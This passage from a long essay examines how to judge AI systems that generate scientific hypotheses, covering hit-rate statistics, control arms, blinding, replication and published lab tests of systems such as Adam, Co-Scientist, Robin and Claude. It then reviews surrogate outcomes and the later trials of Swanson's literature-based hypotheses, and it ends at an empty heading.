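Summing this for i = 8, 9, 10 and 11 gives about 0.078. Doubling that to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.16, so a worthless ranking would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. With ten hits in the top group instead of eight, the p-value would have been 0.04.

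The result doesn't show that the ranking is worthless either. The true hit rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64% in the top group and from 3% to 38% among the controls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

candidates, where p is the average of the two true hit rates and d is the difference between them.

| True hit rate, top-ranked | True hit rate, controls | Candidates needed in each group |
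|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 23 |
| 40% | 15% | 51 |
| 40% | 30% | 364 |

Fisher's test is conservative, so it needs slightly more than this. It is impractical to test 728 drugs on mice just to find out whether a ranking is modestly useful. An evaluator may therefore learn more about a system from a cheap platelet test of many candidates than from a more relevant test of only ten.

### Choosing what to test beside the favourites

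Testing random candidates from the same pool shows whether the system does better than random selection, and testing low-ranked candidates from the system's own list shows whether its ranking is useful. If the bottom 20 of 200 proposals work as often as the top 20, the ranking adds nothing, though the system may still be good at producing candidates.

A funder will usually care most about the comparison with candidates that experts chose without the system, since these show what the laboratory would have achieved anyway. The experts need the same pool of drugs and the same instructions as the system, and a reasonable amount of time, because hurried choices would be too easy to beat.

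Many studies let experts choose which candidates from the system's list to test. This makes sense for finding a drug, but the hit rate then depends on the experts' judgement as well as the quality of the list. One way to separate the two effects is to give the experts two unlabelled lists of drug names, one with the system's top 30 and one with 30 drawn at random, and test five picks from each. If the picks from the system's list succeed more often, the difference can be credited to the system.

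The laboratory also needs ordinary experimental controls. Platelets that receive only the solvent show how much clumping to expect without a drug, and platelets that receive aspirin show that the test can detect an effect. These controls make a hit believable, but they don't show whether the system chose well, because a drug picked at random would be compared with the same controls.

### What to settle before the first result

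The laboratory should write down what counts as a hit before it tests anything. For platelets, a hit might be at least 30% less clumping at a concentration that a patient's blood could reach. The laboratory also has to specify how many donors' platelets a compound must work on. If a useless compound has a 5% chance of passing with one donor's platelets, its chance of passing with at least one of four donors is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

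*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) argues that science suits AI partly because nature, unlike a business rival, does not try to deceive anyone. Laboratory staff can still deceive themselves, especially when they decide which cells to exclude or where a signal begins. *Blinding* prevents this. Someone outside the team puts each compound in a coded tube and randomly assigns its position on the plate, and the person analysing the data works from the codes until the list of hits is final. Blinding matters more when the study has an expert arm, because the expert may also run the laboratory.

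The report should list every candidate, including any that would not dissolve. If a paper describes only the hits, readers cannot tell whether four hits came from 5 candidates or from 40.

A second laboratory should then retest the hits, mixed with some of the failures under new codes. Suppose 20 of 200 compounds work, and the test passes 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The first laboratory will find 16 real hits and 9 false ones, so about a third of its hits are false. If the second laboratory makes independent errors, it will confirm about 13 of the real hits and probably none or one of the false ones. If both laboratories use the same faulty batch of cells, however, the second might confirm all nine false hits.

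Outsiders can also catch errors of interpretation. The A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the paper was later corrected, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

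### The laboratory record since 2004

Few published tests of hypothesis generators come close to this design. Zitnik and colleagues call the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal". The table lists some of the best-known tests in rough order.

| System and subject | Who made the final choice | Candidates tested | Hits | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text-mining program, on enlarged hearts (2004) | Researchers | 1 reported | 1 | Animals without the drug |
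| Adam, a robot, on yeast genes (2009) | The robot | 20 | 12 | Normal yeast |
| KnIT, a text-mining program, on enzymes that modify p53 (2014 and 2018) | Researchers, guided by the ranking | Several | 6 likely | What chance would give |
| IBM Watson, on proteins in the nervous disease ALS (2018) | The program's top ten | 10 | 5 | Tissue from people without the disease |
| Co-Scientist, on leukaemia drugs (2026) | Oncologists and other experts | 8 single drugs | 4 | Cells without leukaemia |
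| Co-Scientist, on liver scarring (2025) | Experts | 3 targets | 2 | 2 targets that a scientist chose, with no hits |
| Robin, on an eye disease (2025) | Researchers, from ranked lists | 15 | At least 2 | Solvent alone |
| Chalmers' system, on yeast chemistry (2026) | The system | 9 | 3 | Another amino acid |
| Claude, on protein binders (2026) | Claude | 1,320 | 354 | Past design campaigns, and one Claude model against another |

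Most of the comparisons in the last column test the drug or the gene. The liver and binder tests also compare methods of choosing candidates. The KnIT result provides less direct evidence about the ranking.

### Text miners and a yeast robot

*Knowledge discovery by automated identification and ranking of implicit relationships* (Wren et al., 2004) describes a program that applied the ABC model to MEDLINE and ranked the new pairs by how far their shared connections exceeded those expected in a random network. Wren and colleagues used it to find compounds that might affect cardiac hypertrophy, a harmful thickening of the heart muscle, and reported that one of them, the antipsychotic drug chlorpromazine, slowed the thickening in rodents. This was a real advance on rediscovering the fish oil hypothesis. The result is decent evidence about chlorpromazine, but one success cannot show whether the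 drugs ranked second to twentieth would have worked, or whether twenty common drugs picked at random would have done as well.

Ross King's team built Adam, a robotic system, to identify the genes for known yeast enzymes that biologists had not yet matched to any gene. Adam represented its hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. The team's 2009 paper, *The Automation of Science*, reports that the experiments supported 12 of Adam's 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The team then confirmed conclusions by hand. This is a useful check on the robot, but a repeat by another laboratory would be more convincing. The 60% success rate is impressive only if randomly chosen genes would rarely pass the same growth tests.

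In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), King's team had an earlier version of the robot work out part of a yeast pathway that biologists already understood, and compared several ways of choosing the next experiment. The robot's method did about as well as people. It cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. This tested how efficiently the robot could reach a known answer rather than whether its new hypotheses were true, but later studies could easily have included the same comparison with random choice.

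Adam's successor, Eve, screened possible drugs. *Genesis* (2024) reports that Eve's choice of compounds outperformed standard screening, but the comparison came from an economic model, not a side-by-side test of two groups of compounds. Eve's most significant finding was that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including drug-resistant forms of the enzyme.

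KnIT, a system from IBM and Baylor College of Medicine, analysed papers about p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and ranked the kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules) most likely to act on it. *Automated Hypothesis Generation Based on Mining Scientific Literature* (Spangler and colleagues, 2014) reported a successful test on older papers and encouraging early experiments. In a follow-up, Choi and colleagues (2018) found that many of the best-ranked kinases bound p53 and attached phosphate to it, with a p-value of 0.005. They counted six likely p53 kinases and studied one, NEK2, in detail. This is stronger evidence than a single hit because it concerns a group of top-ranked candidates, although kinases that act on p53 are a narrow and well-studied subject.

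Bakkar and colleagues (2018) used IBM Watson to look for proteins involved in ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Watson analyzed abstracts about RNA-binding proteins already linked to ALS, then ranked the rest of the roughly 1,500 RNA-binding proteins by how similar their literature was to that of the known ones. After running a time-sliced test of the method, the team examined the top ten candidates in tissue from ALS patients and from people without neurological disease. They found significant changes in five proteins that nobody had linked to ALS before.

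The past-data test checks the ranking, and the tissue work complements it by testing new proteins. The base rate is still uncertain, because ALS damages tissue so badly that many proteins may change as a result. Testing ten proteins from the middle of Watson's list would show how common such changes are. A change in a protein may also be a consequence of the disease rather than a cause.

### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

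In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) had the AI system search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against 34 types of cancer. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five, mainly for how they might act on the disease. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. The team then asked the system, without giving it expert feedback, for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of these, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells.

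Four hits in eight is hard to interpret because many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish at a high enough dose, and the oncologists' selection may have contributed as much as the system's ranking. The main results include no drugs drawn at random or from lower down the list. Testing twenty random drugs from the same 2,300 on the same cells would have provided a base rate. Binimetinib was also a less surprising hit than the others, since it had already been through a Phase II trial in leukaemia, where it had limited benefit on its own.

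The KIRA6 result shows why the threshold matters. Gottweis and colleagues tested KIRA6 on four kinds of leukaemia cell and one kind of non-leukaemia cell. The table gives the concentration needed for half the maximum effect, so a lower number means a more potent drug.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
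| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (no leukaemia) | 180 |

The paper emphasises the large, 18-fold gap in KIRA6's potency between KG-1a and TK6. But the drug was only slightly more potent against NOMO-1 than against the cells without leukaemia, and it was several times less potent against the other two leukaemia lines. KIRA6 is a hit if a hit only has to kill some leukaemia cells at a dose that spares the control cells, but a failure if it has to do so in most types of leukaemia cell. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug suits leukaemias made of primitive, stem-like cells. That is a reasonable new hypothesis, but it has to be tested on new cell lines because it is based on results from these four.

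The team also tested seven drug combinations. Most responses in MOLM-13 cells were synergistic, meaning that the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict, while KG-1a cells showed a mixture of synergy and antagonism. Here too, random combinations would be a useful comparison, because these results don't show how often two cancer drugs happen to be synergistic in MOLM-13 cells. Gottweis and colleagues describe the leukaemia experiments as a quick reality check before more expensive studies, which is a fair summary of what they can support.

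### The liver test and its human rival

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared drug targets suggested by AI with targets chosen by a human, a comparison the leukaemia work lacked. The team asked Co-Scientist which proteins that control gene activity might drive liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and the system suggested three targets. Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led the work, picked two others from the literature. The team then tested drugs against all five on *organoids*, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from stem cells, adding each drug at the same time as a substance that causes scarring.

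Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells, but drugs against Peltz's two targets did not. Three other drugs already known to be effective also worked, so the test could evidently detect an effective drug.

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that two of the AI system's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's did, but doesn't mention that chance could easily produce such a gap among five candidates. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.40. Even if all three of the system's targets had worked and neither of Peltz's had, the p-value would have been 0.10, so the comparison could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

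The hit count also depends on whether one counts targets or drugs. The team tested five drugs against Co-Scientist's targets, including three against a protein called BRD4, but only one drug against each of Peltz's targets. Counting drugs gives Co-Scientist four hits in five and Peltz none in two, with a p-value of 0.14, but the three BRD4 drugs are hardly independent. Testing three drugs against one target also gives that target three chances to succeed.

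A failure in the organoids may not mean that Peltz chose badly. Drugs against one of his targets, EZH2, had already reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, so either the mouse results were misleading or the organoids did not reproduce a real effect. Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, prevented 91% of a change in how the cells packed their DNA. This is the most publicised number, but it does not measure how much scarring the drug prevented.

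Despite its limitations, the liver study took a sound approach, and a larger version would be feasible, since the team assessed 25 drugs in these organoids. Several specialists and Co-Scientist could each name ten targets in advance, and a technician who did not know the source of each target could test one drug for it.

### Robin and ripasudil

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The system proposed treating the disease by helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. It listed 30 drugs that might do this and ranked them in a tournament judged by a language model. The researchers tested the top five and found that one, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Other researchers had already shown this effect in similar cells, so the first hit confirmed that Robin had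 made good use of the literature.

Robin then proposed a second set of drugs based on the results, and the researchers tested ten. Ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma, did best. It acts on the same enzyme as Y-27632, so the two hits are closer to one successful idea than to two independent ones.

The measured size of the effect depended on who analysed the data. In the 2025 preprint, Robin's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase over solvent alone, while a human analysis of the same experiment showed a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a report on the version that *Nature* published in 2026, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues explain that scientists make different choices about which cells to count in such data. Robin can run ten separate analyses and combine them, but this doesn't correct an error that all ten share. The team could have avoided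 most of the uncertainty by first setting the counting rules on old data.

The preprint lists five candidates for the first round, but the blog post *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports ten. The higher number is probably a slip, but if correct, it would halve the hit rate for that round. The researchers also fed the cells fluorescent beads, which were easier to obtain than the material Robin had suggested. Beads are a reasonable substitute, though a drug that helps cells swallow beads may not help them as much with real debris.

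A control arm would have taken little extra work. The cells spent one hour with the drug and three with the beads, and 25 of Robin's first 30 candidates remained untested. Adding the bottom five would have taken little more than another plate, and testing five random eye drugs would have shown how often the test gives a positive result. Without these controls, ripasudil is an interesting single success. The *Nature* version adds tests in cells taken more directly from human retinas and a second compound, KL001, that acts through the cells' daily clock. Both additions strengthen the case for the biology, but they come from the same team.

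### Nine yeast hypotheses

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a yeast research system developed at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and reports the result for every hypothesis tested, including the failures. The developers combined logical rules mined from yeast databases with measurements of amino acids in mutant strains to produce 1,933 hypotheses, each linking the level of an amino acid to how well yeast withstands some stress. The system gave each hypothesis a weight and picked highly weighted ones to test. Language-model agents designed the experiments and robots did most of the laboratory work, while people prepared solutions, moved some plates and checked that the plans were safe.

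A typical experiment gave yeast a poison such as caffeine, with or without extra arginine, and measured growth. Another amino acid, usually alanine, served as a control for the possibility that any extra nutrient would have the same effect. The nine hypotheses can yield three quite different hit rates:

| What counts as a success | Successes out of 9 |
|---|---|
| The amino acid clearly changed the effect of the stress | 6 |
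| It also did so in the predicted direction | 3 |
| The amino acid also built up inside the cells as predicted | 1 |

The middle row is the fairest for most purposes, because it counts a hypothesis that predicts the wrong direction as wrong. Of the six clear effects, three went in the predicted direction and three in the opposite one, as random guessing would give on average. Six results are too few to rule out that the system predicts much better than chance. The system's choice of what to test looks more promising than its predictions, but even that is uncertain without yeast tests of randomly chosen amino acids and poisons.

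In one experiment, the system predicted that extra glutamate would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid. Instead, glutamate gave slight protection, and alanine, the control, almost cancelled the acid's effect. A laboratory that tested only glutamate would have missed the largest effect in the experiment.

The nine hypotheses are also not independent. The system proposed one of them, that aminoadipate would protect yeast from formic acid, after analysing an earlier failure, and it turned out to be right. An AI scientist should learn from failures in this way, though this is a single case. Another hypothesis needed no new experiment because it was already testable with the control data from the aminoadipate test. The university's September announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), gives no hit counts, so readers have to go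 to the paper to learn that most of the predictions failed.

Testing the ranking would now be straightforward. The robots could test the 30 hypotheses with the highest weights and the 30 with the lowest, in random order. Yeast grows quickly, so this is one of the few areas of biology where testing 60 hypotheses is realistic.

### Claude's protein binders

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes the largest test in the record, in which two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, used publicly available design programs to design small proteins that bind to given targets. Outside laboratories then made and measured the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, a smooth bacterial protein, was confirmed to bind. The report states that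 it leaves out a sixteenth target because that protein clumped together and gave inconclusive measurements.

Adaptyv, one of the outside laboratories, received the designs without knowing which model had made each one, and measured binding at five concentrations, in duplicate. These precautions make the comparison between the two models trustworthy. When both worked on all their targets at once, with the same time and computing limits, Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% and Opus 4.8 had 22.6%. Each model made 30 designs for each of 13 targets, so these rates correspond to 104 and 88 hits out of 390. The p-value is about 0.18, so the test did not clearly show a difference between the models.

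Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Focusing on a single target may have helped, but Mythos Preview also had up to 2,500 GPU hours per target, compared with 12,500 for all 13 targets in the other arrangement. The target lists also differed slightly.

The comparison with people is less direct. Anthropic compares its results with a typical hit rate of 10% to 15%, which it calculated from a public database of earlier designs. Adaptyv also compares them with its own design competitions. In Mythos Preview's single-target runs, 40% of the designs for the protein RBX1 bound to it, compared with 3.7% of competition entries, and the model's best binder was several times stronger than the competition winner. For another target, TREM2, Claude's best hit rate was 80%, compared with 38.3% in the competition. Claude's best designs beat the winners in five of six competitions,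 all but the one on the Nipah virus.

Gaps as large as the one for RBX1 are not luck, but they could have several causes, since competition entrants varied in skill, worked at an earlier date and probably had less computing power. A better test would give experienced designers the same tools, hours and GPUs as Claude today, and mix their designs with Claude's under coded labels. It could also include an arm that runs one of the public design programs with its standard settings. Comparing that arm's results with Claude's would show how much Claude's choices add to programs that were already good.

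Such a test would need more targets rather than more designs. Hit rates ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target, so two designs for the same protein tend to succeed or fail together. Easy targets could therefore raise a system's hit rate more than better design would. For the same reason, 1,320 designs for 15 targets provide much less information than designs for 1,320 different targets would.

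Protein binding can support samples of this size because a laboratory can make the molecules by machine and measure them within days or weeks. The test is also narrow, since someone has already chosen the target and the design only has to bind to it. For a hypothesis about disease to be right, the target must also matter in patients, and blocking it must help them. A system that designs working binders 35% of the time could therefore be right far less often about which proteins to bind. Adaptyv lists the work that remains after binding, from making the protein stable and manufacturable to showing that it works in living cells, in organoids and finally in the body. EPA's effect on platelets was similarly easy to measure in a tube, years before anyone knew whether EPA would help a patient with Raynaud's.

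## Following a hypothesis until the answer is settled

A positive laboratory result should make a funder more confident in a hypothesis, by an amount that depends on the base rate and the test's error rates.

### What one positive result is worth

Suppose a hypothesis generator proposes 1,000 drugs for Raynaud's, and 2% of them would help patients. A laboratory test passes 80% of the drugs that would help and 10% of those that would not. Every drug that passes goes to another laboratory for a second test with the same error rates.

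| | Drugs that help | Drugs that don't | Chance that a drug helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one positive result | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| After two, with independent errors | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| After two, with a shared flaw | 12.8 | 51.6 | 20% |

The calculation is shorter in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.10 = 8. The odds start at 2 to 98, or 0.020, and rise to 0.16 (a probability of 14%) after one positive result and 1.3 (57%) after two. If a drug fails the first test, the probability falls from 2% to about 0.5%.

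The last row assumes that both laboratories measure clumping in the usual way, by shining light through the plasma, which becomes clearer as the platelets clump. A compound that clouds the plasma will therefore appear to prevent clumping in both laboratories. Suppose 5% of the useless drugs do this. The other useless drugs pass each test by chance about 5.3% of the time, so each test still passes 10% of useless drugs overall. But a useless drug that passes the first test has about a 53% chance of passing the second, rather than 10%, so the second result multiplies the odds by only 0.80/0.53, or 1.5.

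If the two tests were always wrong in the same cases, the second would add no information and the chance would stay at 14%. A funder who can afford only one more test should therefore usually choose one that works differently, such as measuring bleeding time in volunteers, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

### How often early results hold up

The error rates above are invented, but the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology gives some idea of the real ones. The cancer researchers who forecast too optimistically were predicting the results of this project's early repeats. The project finished in 2021, having repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers. Errington and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), judged the repeats by several criteria, such as whether the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction. About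 40% of the original positive effects met most of these criteria, and the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers.

If true effects replicate 80% of the time and false ones 10%, then a 40% success rate implies that

(0.40 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 43%

of the original effects were real. This is only a rough estimate, because a real effect may fail to replicate when the new laboratory uses slightly different cells. The project had also planned 193 experiments and had to drop most of them, often because it could not get the materials or enough detail about the methods. The experiments that it completed may not be typical of the rest.

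Replication shows that an effect recurs under similar conditions, but a funder also needs to know whether it carries over to patients. Minikel and colleagues, in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), studied this for early evidence from genetics. If people who carry a variant of a gene are more or less likely to have a disease, a drug that acts on that gene's protein might treat it. Drug programmes with such genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first trials to approval as programmes without it. At that ratio, if 8% of unsupported programmes succeed, about 21% of supported ones will.

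Genetic support is one of the better early scores in medicine, yet nearly 80% of the supported programmes in this example still fail. It probably predicts success relatively well because the evidence comes from people rather than from cells or mice. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene, as one would expect if the evidence reflected causes.

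Scannell and Bosley, in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), modelled how much the predictive validity of a test matters in the search for drugs. They described it by the correlation ρ between a candidate's score in the test and its benefit in patients. A simple version of the model has normally distributed scores. If a laboratory tests N candidates and picks the best, the expected benefit of its choice, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

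ρ × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected highest score among N candidates. With 100 candidates, m is about 2.5, so a test with ρ = 0.4 yields a benefit of 1.0, and one with ρ = 0.5 yields 1.25. To get 1.25 from the weaker test, the laboratory would have to screen about 700 candidates.

Scannell and Bosley found even larger trade-offs when successes are rare. A change of 0.1 in the correlation could matter as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested. They note that many people in drug discovery would regard such a change as small or unknowable. A hypothesis generator mostly increases the number of candidates, so a laboratory with a poor test may gain little from it.

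### When the measurement improves and the patients die

Trials often use a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about because it changes sooner. The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns heart rhythm. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them expecting to save lives.

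The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), reported by Echt and colleagues in 1991, tested that expectation. The trial randomised only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats, so the surrogate had improved in every participant. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The reasoning before CAST was another ABC inference. The drugs reduced the extra beats, and the extra beats were associated with sudden death. Both links were correct, but the drugs could also cause fatal rhythms. A surrogate reliably predicts how a treatment will affect patients only if the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate, and early research rarely reveals all the other ways a treatment affects patients. In the earlier calculation, a surrogate like this one is a flaw shared by every trial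 that uses it, so ten trials showing fewer extra beats would have been no better evidence about deaths than one.

### Fish oil after 1986

Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil and Raynaud's was tested in only one small trial. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the full report, covers 32 patients with primary or secondary Raynaud's. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold triggered an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks.

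The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's. Among patients with that form who had an attack in the first cold test, 5 of 11 on fish oil had none when tested again at a later visit, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. The report gives a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.16, so the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies. Finger blood pressure in the coldest water was also 32 mm Hg higher on fish oil than on olive oil (p = 0.02).

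Those are surrogate outcomes too. Patients want fewer attacks at home, and the published abstract gives no figures for those.

Swanson's article probably did not prompt the trial. The trial's abstract doesn't mention him, and it justifies the study by the effects of omega-3 fatty acids on blood vessels that are short of blood. This overlaps with his argument, which used blood vessel reactivity as one of its linking terms, but rheumatologists could easily have thought of it themselves. The trial is still a fair test of his prediction, though it is poor evidence that the prediction sped up research.

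A result in 20 patients is too little evidence to call Swanson's connection "later verified", as Preiss and Stevenson do and as papers on literature-based discovery often do. Later treatment reviews add little, because nobody seems to have run a large trial. Fish oil has not become a standard treatment, and doctors usually start with a calcium-channel blocker such as nifedipine. The sample entry for this hypothesis specified a trial with at least 300 patients by the end of 1996, so the correct verdict on that date would have been "untested", as it would be today.

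### Magnesium and indomethacin

In 1988 Swanson proposed that magnesium deficiency plays a part in migraine. Two German trials of magnesium supplements, published in the same journal in 1996, reached different results. In the trial by Peikert and colleagues, which had 81 patients, attack frequency fell by 42% on magnesium and 16% on placebo. In the trial by Pfaffenrath and colleagues, 10 of 35 patients responded to magnesium and 10 of 34 responded to placebo. The trials used different magnesium salts, which may explain the disagreement.

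In 2012, a guideline from two American medical societies rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine. This is the best outcome of any of Swanson's predictions, though the trials behind the rating are small. They also tested whether supplements help, which is not quite the same as his hypothesis that magnesium deficiency contributes to migraine, since supplements could prevent attacks in people who were never deficient.

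In 1996, Smalheiser and Swanson wrote about a connection between indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, and Alzheimer's disease. By Preiss and Stevenson's count, six papers had already linked the two directly. One of the earlier studies was a six-month trial, published by Rogers and colleagues in 1993, in which patients on indomethacin held steady while those on placebo got worse. Only 28 patients completed it. A replication test that counts this trial as confirmation is mistaken, because the trial was published three years before the 1996 paper.

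In 2008, de Jong and colleagues reported that indomethacin had no clear effect on Alzheimer's disease in a one-year trial of 51 patients. Patients on the drug declined slightly less, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. A much larger trial of two related drugs, naproxen and celecoxib, did not find that they prevented the disease. The indomethacin hypothesis is probably best classed as tested but unresolved, and unlikely to be true.

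### Oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease

Smalheiser and Swanson also published an article on oestrogen and Alzheimer's in 1996, mainly to look for mechanisms that could explain a benefit other researchers already suspected. Preiss and Stevenson found 25 earlier papers that connected oestrogen with the disease. The claim is still the most instructive of the group, because researchers have tested it for three decades and the apparent answer has changed several times.

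#### The favourable years

According to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), more than a quarter of American women in the 1990s took oestrogen, alone or with a progestogen, partly on the assumption that it would reduce dementia. The evidence came from observational studies, which compare women who chose to take hormones with women who did not. Nerattini, Jett and colleagues report in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of menopause hormone therapy* (2023) that earlier reviews of such studies generally found a 22% to 46% lower risk of Alzheimer's or dementia among users.

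There were good reasons for caution even then. Women who took hormones tended to be better educated and healthier, and education and good health are both associated with less dementia. Dementia can also affect who takes hormones. A woman in its early stages may stop renewing her prescription, which makes current users look healthier. For reasons like this, Vinogradova, Dening and colleagues (2021), in *Use of menopausal hormone therapy and risk of dementia*, ignored all prescriptions from the three years before diagnosis.

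#### The trial that reversed the verdict

The Women's Health Initiative was a set of very large American trials that randomly assigned women to hormones or placebo. Its memory study followed women aged 65 and over without dementia at the start. *Estrogen plus progestin and the incidence of dementia and mild cognitive impairment* (2003) reports the results of combined therapy in 4,532 women followed for about four years. Forty women on hormones developed probable dementia, compared with 21 on placebo. The *hazard ratio*, which compares the rates of new cases in the two groups, was 2.05 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.48).

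The best trial available found that combined therapy about doubled the risk of dementia, which it was supposed to reduce. The increase was 23 extra cases a year among 10,000 women. The treatment made no clear difference to mild cognitive impairment, a less serious loss of memory that often comes before dementia. That is slightly odd if the hormones were speeding up the ordinary course of the disease.

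The result for oestrogen alone followed in 2004. The table of trials in *Estrogen and the Risk of Cognitive Decline* (Bortz, Klatt and Wallace, 2021) lists 28 cases on oestrogen and 19 on placebo, with a hazard ratio of 1.49. The confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.66, so the result was compatible with anything from a modest benefit to serious harm.

The main outcome also changed during the study. *Women's midlife*, a recent review, explains that the investigators switched it from Alzheimer's to dementia of any kind because fewer women developed Alzheimer's than expected. The switch was reasonable for a trial short of cases, but anyone scoring the original claim about Alzheimer's has to decide whether the trial tested it. Alzheimer's was the most common diagnosis in both groups of the combined trial, though another review, *Estrogen, menopause, and Alzheimer's disease*, maintains that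 the increase in dementia did not extend to Alzheimer's.

#### Fewer deaths after 18 years

The women stopped taking the study drugs in 2002 and 2004, but the investigators kept recording deaths and their causes. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Long-term All-Cause and Cause-Specific Mortality* (Manson, Aragaki and colleagues, 2017) covers all 27,347 women in the two hormone trials, aged 50 to 79 when they joined, over a median of 18 years. The table shows deaths from Alzheimer's or another dementia.

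| Treatment | Hormones | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen alone | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.94) |
| Combined therapy | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.93 (0.77 to 1.11) |
| Both trials together | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.98) |

For oestrogen alone, the best estimate moved from 49% more dementia to 26% fewer dementia deaths. These findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is based on diagnoses over about five years in women aged 65 and over, and the second on deaths over 18 years in a wider age range. Death certificates often leave out dementia, but the women were randomly assigned to their groups, so this should happen about equally in both.

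The 2017 result deserves weight because it compares randomised groups and because more than 98% of the women had complete records of whether they had died. It rests on roughly 300 dementia deaths in the oestrogen-alone trial, while the 2004 result rested on 47 diagnoses. But Manson and colleagues examined many causes of death besides dementia, and they warn that the p-values are not adjusted for this. A p-value of 0.01 is much less surprising when it is the lowest of a dozen or more.

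#### Was the trial too late?

Many researchers attribute the conflict between the observational studies and the trial to timing. Under the *critical window* hypothesis, oestrogen protects the brain only if a woman starts it around menopause, and the women in the memory study started at least a decade too late. Nerattini and colleagues found the pattern this hypothesis predicts when they pooled observational studies. Women who used oestrogen alone in midlife had a 32% lower risk of dementia than women who did not, while use late in life was associated with a slightly higher risk.

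The randomised evidence is less kind to the idea. Bortz and colleagues note that the reduction in dementia deaths at 18 years came mainly from women who had joined in their seventies, which is the opposite of what a critical window predicts. Their table also includes a trial designed to compare early and late starters, with 567 women followed for nearly five years. Oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, had no effect on memory whether women started within six years of menopause or more than ten years after it. A four-year trial in women with an average age of 53 found no benefit for thinking or memory either. (One of the three works for a company that sells choline, the nutrient the article recommends studying, but that has little bearing on its summary of these trials.)

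Neither trial could settle the matter, because hardly anyone in her fifties develops dementia. A rough calculation shows what a decisive trial would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio h, a trial with two equal groups needs about

31 / (ln h)²

cases. For a reduction of 25%, h is 0.75 and the trial needs about 380 cases. In the placebo group of the memory study, women developed dementia at a rate of 22 per 10,000 a year. At that rate, 380 cases would require some 20,000 women followed for ten years, and the ten years could not usefully begin until the women were about 65. A trial that recruited women of 50 in 2027 would therefore report in the early 2050s.

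#### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

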